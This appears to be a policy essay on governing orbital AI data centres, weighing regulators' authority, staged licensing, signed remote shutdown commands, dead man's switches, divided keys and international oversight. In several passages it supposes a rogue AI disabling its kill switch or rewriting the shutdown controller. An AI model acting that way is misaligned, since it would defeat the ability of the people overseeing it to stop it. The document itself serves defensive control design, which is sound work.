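The FAA has a stronger claim, because its payload reviews already cover national security. It could refuse to clear computing satellites that had no shutdown system. But nobody has tested whether this power covers software that a company uploads years after launch.

The Commerce Department may eventually regulate orbital computing. Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit* describes an executive order that told the department to evaluate ways of regulating novel space activities. It also notes that members of Congress have been trying for nearly a decade to pass a comprehensive commercial space law. Such a law would be the safest basis for rules on orbital computing, since SpaceX could not argue that an agency had claimed powers Congress had not given it.

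LaRivee and Petit want more scrutiny of ownership from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign stakes in American companies for security risks. They report that Gulf investors bought an estimated $15–17 billion of shares in SpaceX's listing. Those stakes bring little control while Musk has more than four fifths of the votes, and the committee cannot review an American's control of an American company.

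### Approval in stages

The Secure World Foundation has proposed approving very large constellations in stages. The FCC did this with Starlink's second generation. SpaceX applied for nearly 30,000 satellites, and the FCC approved 7,500 in 2022 and another 7,500 in January 2026. It deferred the remaining 14,988, which SpaceX wanted to fly above 600 kilometres, according to SatNews (2026). The satellites were still largely unproven in orbit, and further expansion would depend on how they performed there, according to Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites*.

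Starmind's deadlines instead penalise SpaceX for launching too slowly. Under a staged licence, SpaceX might first launch 1,000 satellites with 120 kilowatts of computing each, or 120 megawatts in total. Before launching more, it would have to show outside testers that it could switch the satellites off, recover from a lost connection and dispose of failed satellites. A regulator could refuse the next 1,000 without disrupting existing customers, whereas revoking the licence of a full constellation would disrupt millions.

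SpaceX still needs the FCC to approve a debris plan for any Starmind satellites above 600 kilometres, and Canales notes that the company's layout puts nearly all of them there. The review will cover only debris unless Congress or a bolder FCC broadens it.

Blue Origin's application is still pending, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026), so the FCC could also start by attaching conditions to it. But conditions that applied only to Blue Origin would protect SpaceX from competition, which is another reason to set them by statute for everyone.

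### How remote shutdown would work

Satellites already have to carry one kind of off switch. The ITU's Radio Regulations require a way to stop a satellite's radio transmissions by remote command, so that it cannot go on interfering with others. The operator normally sends the command, and it does nothing to the computers on board. A shutdown system for AI chips could work like this:

1. A statute names the people who may order a shutdown and the evidence they need. It might require a judge's approval, or let officials act first in an emergency and face a judge the next day.
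2. Those people write a command that lists the satellites, the action and an expiry time. They add a serial number, so that nobody can record the command and send it again later.
3. They sign it with secret digital keys.
4. The command travels to the satellites by laser or radio. The government would need its own transmitter, or at least access to several of the company's, because otherwise the company could refuse to pass the command on.
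5. A small controller on each satellite checks the signature against a public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them.
6. The controller cuts power to the AI chips but leaves the steering and radio on. A satellite that could not steer would be a collision risk.
7. The satellite sends back a signed confirmation.

The shutdown controller has to be separate from the AI chips. If an AI system on those chips could rewrite the controller's software, the switch would fail in the emergency it was built for.

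Officials might be able to check the confirmation from the ground by measuring a satellite's heat. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and astronomers warn that Starmind's waste heat would interfere with infrared telescopes. A satellite that was reported to be off while its chips ran at full power would still give off 120 kilowatts of heat. Measuring that reliably for thousands of moving satellites would require a separate research project.

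A shutdown command fails if the satellites don't receive it, and closing a constellation's ground stations would not stop its chips. A dead man's switch would deal with both problems by making the chips stop unless they received fresh signed permission at regular intervals. Cutting the satellites off from Earth would then eventually shut down the chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed a similar scheme for AI chips on the ground, using a licence that has to be renewed.

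The difficult choice is how long each permission should last. If each lasted a week and the government sent a new one daily, a one-day communications failure would do no harm, but a rogue system could run for up to seven days after the last permission arrived. Permissions that lasted an hour would stop it much sooner, but a solar storm, a software bug or a hostile country's jamming could shut down a service that hospitals and armies might by then rely on.

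### Dividing the keys

If one official holds the only key, that official, or anyone who steals it, can shut down the constellation for any reason. A system can instead require signatures from several people. For example, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system needs at least three of seven trusted outsiders to take part before it can use its master key.

Suppose a shutdown system has five key-holders. In a real emergency, each has a 10% chance of being unreachable or refusing. When somebody wants to misuse the system, each has a 10% chance of going along with it. If their choices are independent, the results are:

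| Signatures required | Chance that a needed shutdown fails | Chance that an improper one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five keys looks like a good compromise, but the protection depends mostly on the holders being independent. If a president could dismiss all five holders, five keys would give little more protection than one. A better group might include a judge, a regulator, someone both parties in Congress chose, the company, and an allied government whose citizens depended on the service.

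The dead man's switch complicates this, because people can also shut the chips down by withholding permission. If four of five holders had to sign each renewal, any two could stop the constellation by refusing. If three of five had to sign, shutting it down would take three people, whether they ordered a shutdown or refused a renewal.

### Bills in Congress and existing hardware

American law does not yet require a satellite to carry a shutdown system for its AI chips. Leicht wrote in 2026 that members of Congress were introducing an "AI Kill Switch Act" to guarantee that the government could stop a dangerous AI deployment on its own. He objects that Congress can create that legal power at any time, but nobody can add a controller to a satellite already in orbit.

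An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, shows what a shutdown law might contain. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer who was training or running such a model. The duty on cluster operators would work well for clusters in orbit, because it falls on whoever runs the hardware. But the bill would have left the company in control of the shutdown, so it would not have helped if the company itself were the threat.

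The best-known bill on chip location is the Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers of Congress introduced in May 2025. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that export-controlled AI chips be equipped with location verification before they leave the country. Sellers would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

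Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay $t$. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Nvidia developed optional software on this principle in 2025 for chips in ordinary data centres. The software reports on the chips but cannot turn them off.

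The Chip Security Act would do little about Starmind. Launching a satellite from Florida is not an export, and radar can already track the satellite's location. Governments need to know what the chips are running and be able to stop them. The Act's indirect effect matters more, because a chip that can prove its identity with a protected key has part of what a shutdown system needs.

Remote shutdown already works on a large scale at SpaceX, which blocked Starlink terminals in Ukraine. The technology is therefore not especially unusual, but SpaceX controlled its use.

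### Who would control the switch

An unreliable shutdown switch could make people feel safer than they are. The company might leave a way around it, a rogue AI might disable it, or officials might never test it for fear of interrupting service. But a reliable switch gives whoever controls it power over everything the satellite constellation does. If much of the world's AI ran in orbit, they could threaten to turn it off to get their way on unrelated matters, such as a trade dispute or a newspaper's coverage.

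Leicht would not let companies launch significant computing without "an ironclad remote oversight and kill switch system" under governments' control, and he would add a dead man's switch for anyone who wanted to be "maximally paranoid". He also calls such oversight "tremendously power-concentrating", so he wants the rules settled well before launch. Otherwise, an emergency could leave no time for debate and give an unconstrained executive control of the switch. He notes that the same hardware could help the United States and China verify an AI treaty.

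Nvidia has made the most direct criticism of kill switches, though not in response to Leicht. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its security chief, David Reber, argued that a hidden control built into a chip creates a weakness that criminals and hostile states will look for. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing such controls, since few foreign customers want hardware that Washington can disable. A week before the piece appeared, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in chips it sold there.

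The Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government announced in 1993, supports Nvidia's argument. It would have let investigators listen to calls by combining two halves of a key held by separate agencies. Dividing the key was sensible, but the mechanism didn't work. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the government's access while keeping the encryption, and the government soon gave up on the device.

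An openly documented power cut-off is safer than a secret backdoor, because outside experts can try to break it before launch and customers know what they are renting. This answers part of Reber's objection, but not the political one. When Commerce restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic still had to decide to obey. A shutdown key would remove that decision, so a company could no longer refuse an unlawful order while it went to court.

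Leicht is right that the choice has to be made before launch. Abuse would be harder if the shutdown key were divided among several holders, a judge automatically reviewed its use, and every use had to be made public. Restoring service should require fewer signatures than stopping it. These safeguards depend on courts and legislatures that can still restrain a president. Where they can't, a government shutdown key could be more dangerous than a company that no government can shut down.

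### Rules for states of registry

An American remote shutdown switch would not reassure Brazil or India, and a Chinese constellation would be outside the reach of American law. Several proposals would therefore set common rules for the countries that register satellites.

The "digital flag state" rule that Yaffe proposed in Bloomberg Law is the easiest to start. The United States could treat American-registered satellites as American territory under its own privacy and export laws without any other country's agreement. But European privacy law would still apply in orbit unless the EU agreed otherwise, and the EU has little reason to agree.

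Yaffe's proposal to make operators use cryptographic attestation is worth keeping even if the rest of the plan is dropped. With attestation, hardware produces signed evidence that nobody has tampered with it. Attestation can also cover software, so a regulator could use it to check which model a satellite was running. A digital flag state that demanded such evidence would supervise operators more closely than any state does now.

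Minimum standards could define the "continuing supervision" that the Outer Space Treaty requires. In 2013 the UN General Assembly recommended that countries supervise their space companies through on-site inspections or regular reports, and enforce the rules by suspending licences or imposing penalties. Stricter standards for computing satellites could require each country to record who controls a constellation, test the constellation's shutdown system every year and tell other governments promptly about serious failures.

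Such standards would matter only if the United States and China agreed to them, because their companies plan the largest constellations. They might agree because each fears an uncontrolled AI system in the other's satellites, and in September they agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Smaller registering countries also have a reason to agree, since a common standard would stop a neighbour from undercutting them. But American officials would resist any rule that let foreigners see military work on commercial satellites.

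Inspection before launch is the most practical way to check hardware, because the satellites are then still in a factory. Inspectors would not need to open all of them. If 5% of a large batch lacked a working cut-off, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

This catches a company that cheats on many satellites but could easily miss one that cheats on only ten. It also cannot verify software uploaded after launch, so inspectors would have to confirm that the controller rejects unauthorised updates.

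In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union proposed placing international inspectors at launch sites to check that nobody was putting weapons into orbit, but the United States did not accept the idea. The United States would be just as reluctant now to let Chinese inspectors near SpaceX's newest chips, and China would be as reluctant to admit American inspectors to its own sites. A group of allies that trusted the same inspectors could start inspections sooner.

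### Limits on how much orbit one company can use

Power Magazine's *Solar Power Satellites and Orbital Data Centers* notes that no binding treaty mechanism limits how many satellites may occupy a band of altitudes. A company could therefore fill a band with satellites until nobody else could safely use it.

The ITU comes closest to rationing. An operator must start using its radio frequencies within seven years of filing. It must then deploy 10% of its constellation within two years of that deadline, half within five and all of it within seven. Starmind's American deadlines follow the same pattern. These rules are meant to stop companies from hoarding frequencies they don't use, so they don't limit a company that actually launches a million satellites. The ITU can also relax them, as it did when it let Rivada Space Networks postpone its first milestone after the company produced evidence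 of funding, manufacturing and launch plans.

Lasers weaken the ITU further, because its Radio Regulations don't cover light. EconoTimes reports that the FCC gave Starmind's backup radio links no protection from interference, so SpaceX would lose little without international priority for them.

A cap on one operator's share of an orbit would need American consent above all, since SpaceX would be the first company to reach the limit. The best argument for the United States to agree is that the cap would also bind Chinese organisations, which filed with the ITU for about 200,000 satellites in December 2025. But a government that expects its own company to outpace its rivals has reason to delay agreeing to a cap.

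### Shared ownership and the example of Intelsat

Countries could also own a constellation together. In 1964 the United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Each member invested roughly in proportion to its expected use of the system, and its votes depended on its investment. Comsat managed the satellites and began with 61% of the shares. Other members disliked that, and the permanent agreement of 1971 gave every government a seat in an assembly and capped each member's votes on the governing board at 40%.

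Intelsat worked for more than three decades, carrying television and telephone calls to countries that could not have built a satellite. It grew to over 140 members. Its members privatised it in 2001, after private competitors and undersea cables had taken much of the traffic.

An Intelsat for AI would appeal to countries such as Canada, Kenya or Brazil, which would get computing that no single government could cut off. If 20 countries split the cost of one gigawatt equally, at Forethought's figure of $35 billion, each would pay $1.75 billion about every five years. The members could also jointly hold the shutdown keys. But the United States or China would still have to supply the chips and rockets and promise not to withhold replacements.

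The precedent is weakest on the motive for sharing. Americans gained whenever another country joined the telephone network, because a call needs people at both ends, but a country with the best AI may gain more by keeping others out. The United States would have better reasons to share if its allies were otherwise likely to rent from China, or if they offered money and launch sites that it needed.

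### Launch sites in other democracies

Launch sites elsewhere would give more governments a say before satellites fly. Leicht thinks they would make oversight less concentrated, and that the few democracies with suitable coastlines would be wise to build them. A host country is a launching state, so it shares liability for damage and has good reason to demand inspections and a shutdown system.

The rockets that fly from the existing sites are far too small to launch computing satellites. New Zealand's site is the busiest, and its Electron rocket lifts about 300 kilograms. At Forethought's estimate of 41 kilograms per kilowatt, one of SpaceX's first computing satellites would weigh nearly five tonnes. A host country would have to attract Starship or a rival of similar size. American agreements on launching from foreign soil usually restrict the host's access to the technology, so Norway, for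 example, could refuse permission for a launch but might never get to inspect the inside of the satellite.

More launch sites could also weaken oversight. If Australia required a shutdown system and Sweden didn't, a company could launch from Sweden. The host countries would need to agree on common conditions before competing for SpaceX's business. American companies would also need a US licence to launch from abroad.

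### Countries without rockets

Most countries can neither launch satellites nor seize an operator's headquarters. Their main interest is keeping orbit usable. The Space Review reports that Starlink satellites made 145,000 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the six months before July 2025, or about 800 a day. A country that launches its first weather satellite in 2035 would have to operate it in much heavier traffic and pay for the extra fuel and tracking. The essay calls for a moratorium on large orbital data centres until countries agree on an inclusive international framework.

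A moratorium would protect those countries' future access to orbit, but it would need the consent of the United States and China, which have the most to lose. It would also favour companies that already have large networks. A guaranteed share of orbit might be easier to negotiate. The ITU already reserves geostationary positions and frequencies for every member, including those without satellites, but nobody has worked out an equivalent for low orbit, where satellites constantly cross each other's paths.

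The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has more than 100 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. The committee does not give members the power to block a launch. In 2019 it adopted 21 voluntary guidelines on keeping space usable, and since 2022 a working group has been discussing whether to add more. Supervision standards could begin there as guidelines, but the committee is poorly suited to anything urgent or unwelcome to the United States, Russia or China.

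The ITU gives small countries more leverage because each has one vote and the results are binding. LaRivee and Petit say such bodies are not yet addressing the governance of data in space, and they want the US government to participate more actively after a period of withdrawal. The ITU's next World Radiocommunication Conference meets in Shanghai in October 2027, and the United States has settled its positions on 20 agenda items, according to SatNews' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX Starmind Constellation* (2026).

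One item on that conference's agenda concerns satellite terminals that operate without the local government's permission, as Starlink's do in Iran. A strong rule against them would help governments refuse orbital AI services they could not control, but it would also help governments that want to keep their citizens offline. Countries that agree on restraining SpaceX may therefore vote on opposite sides.
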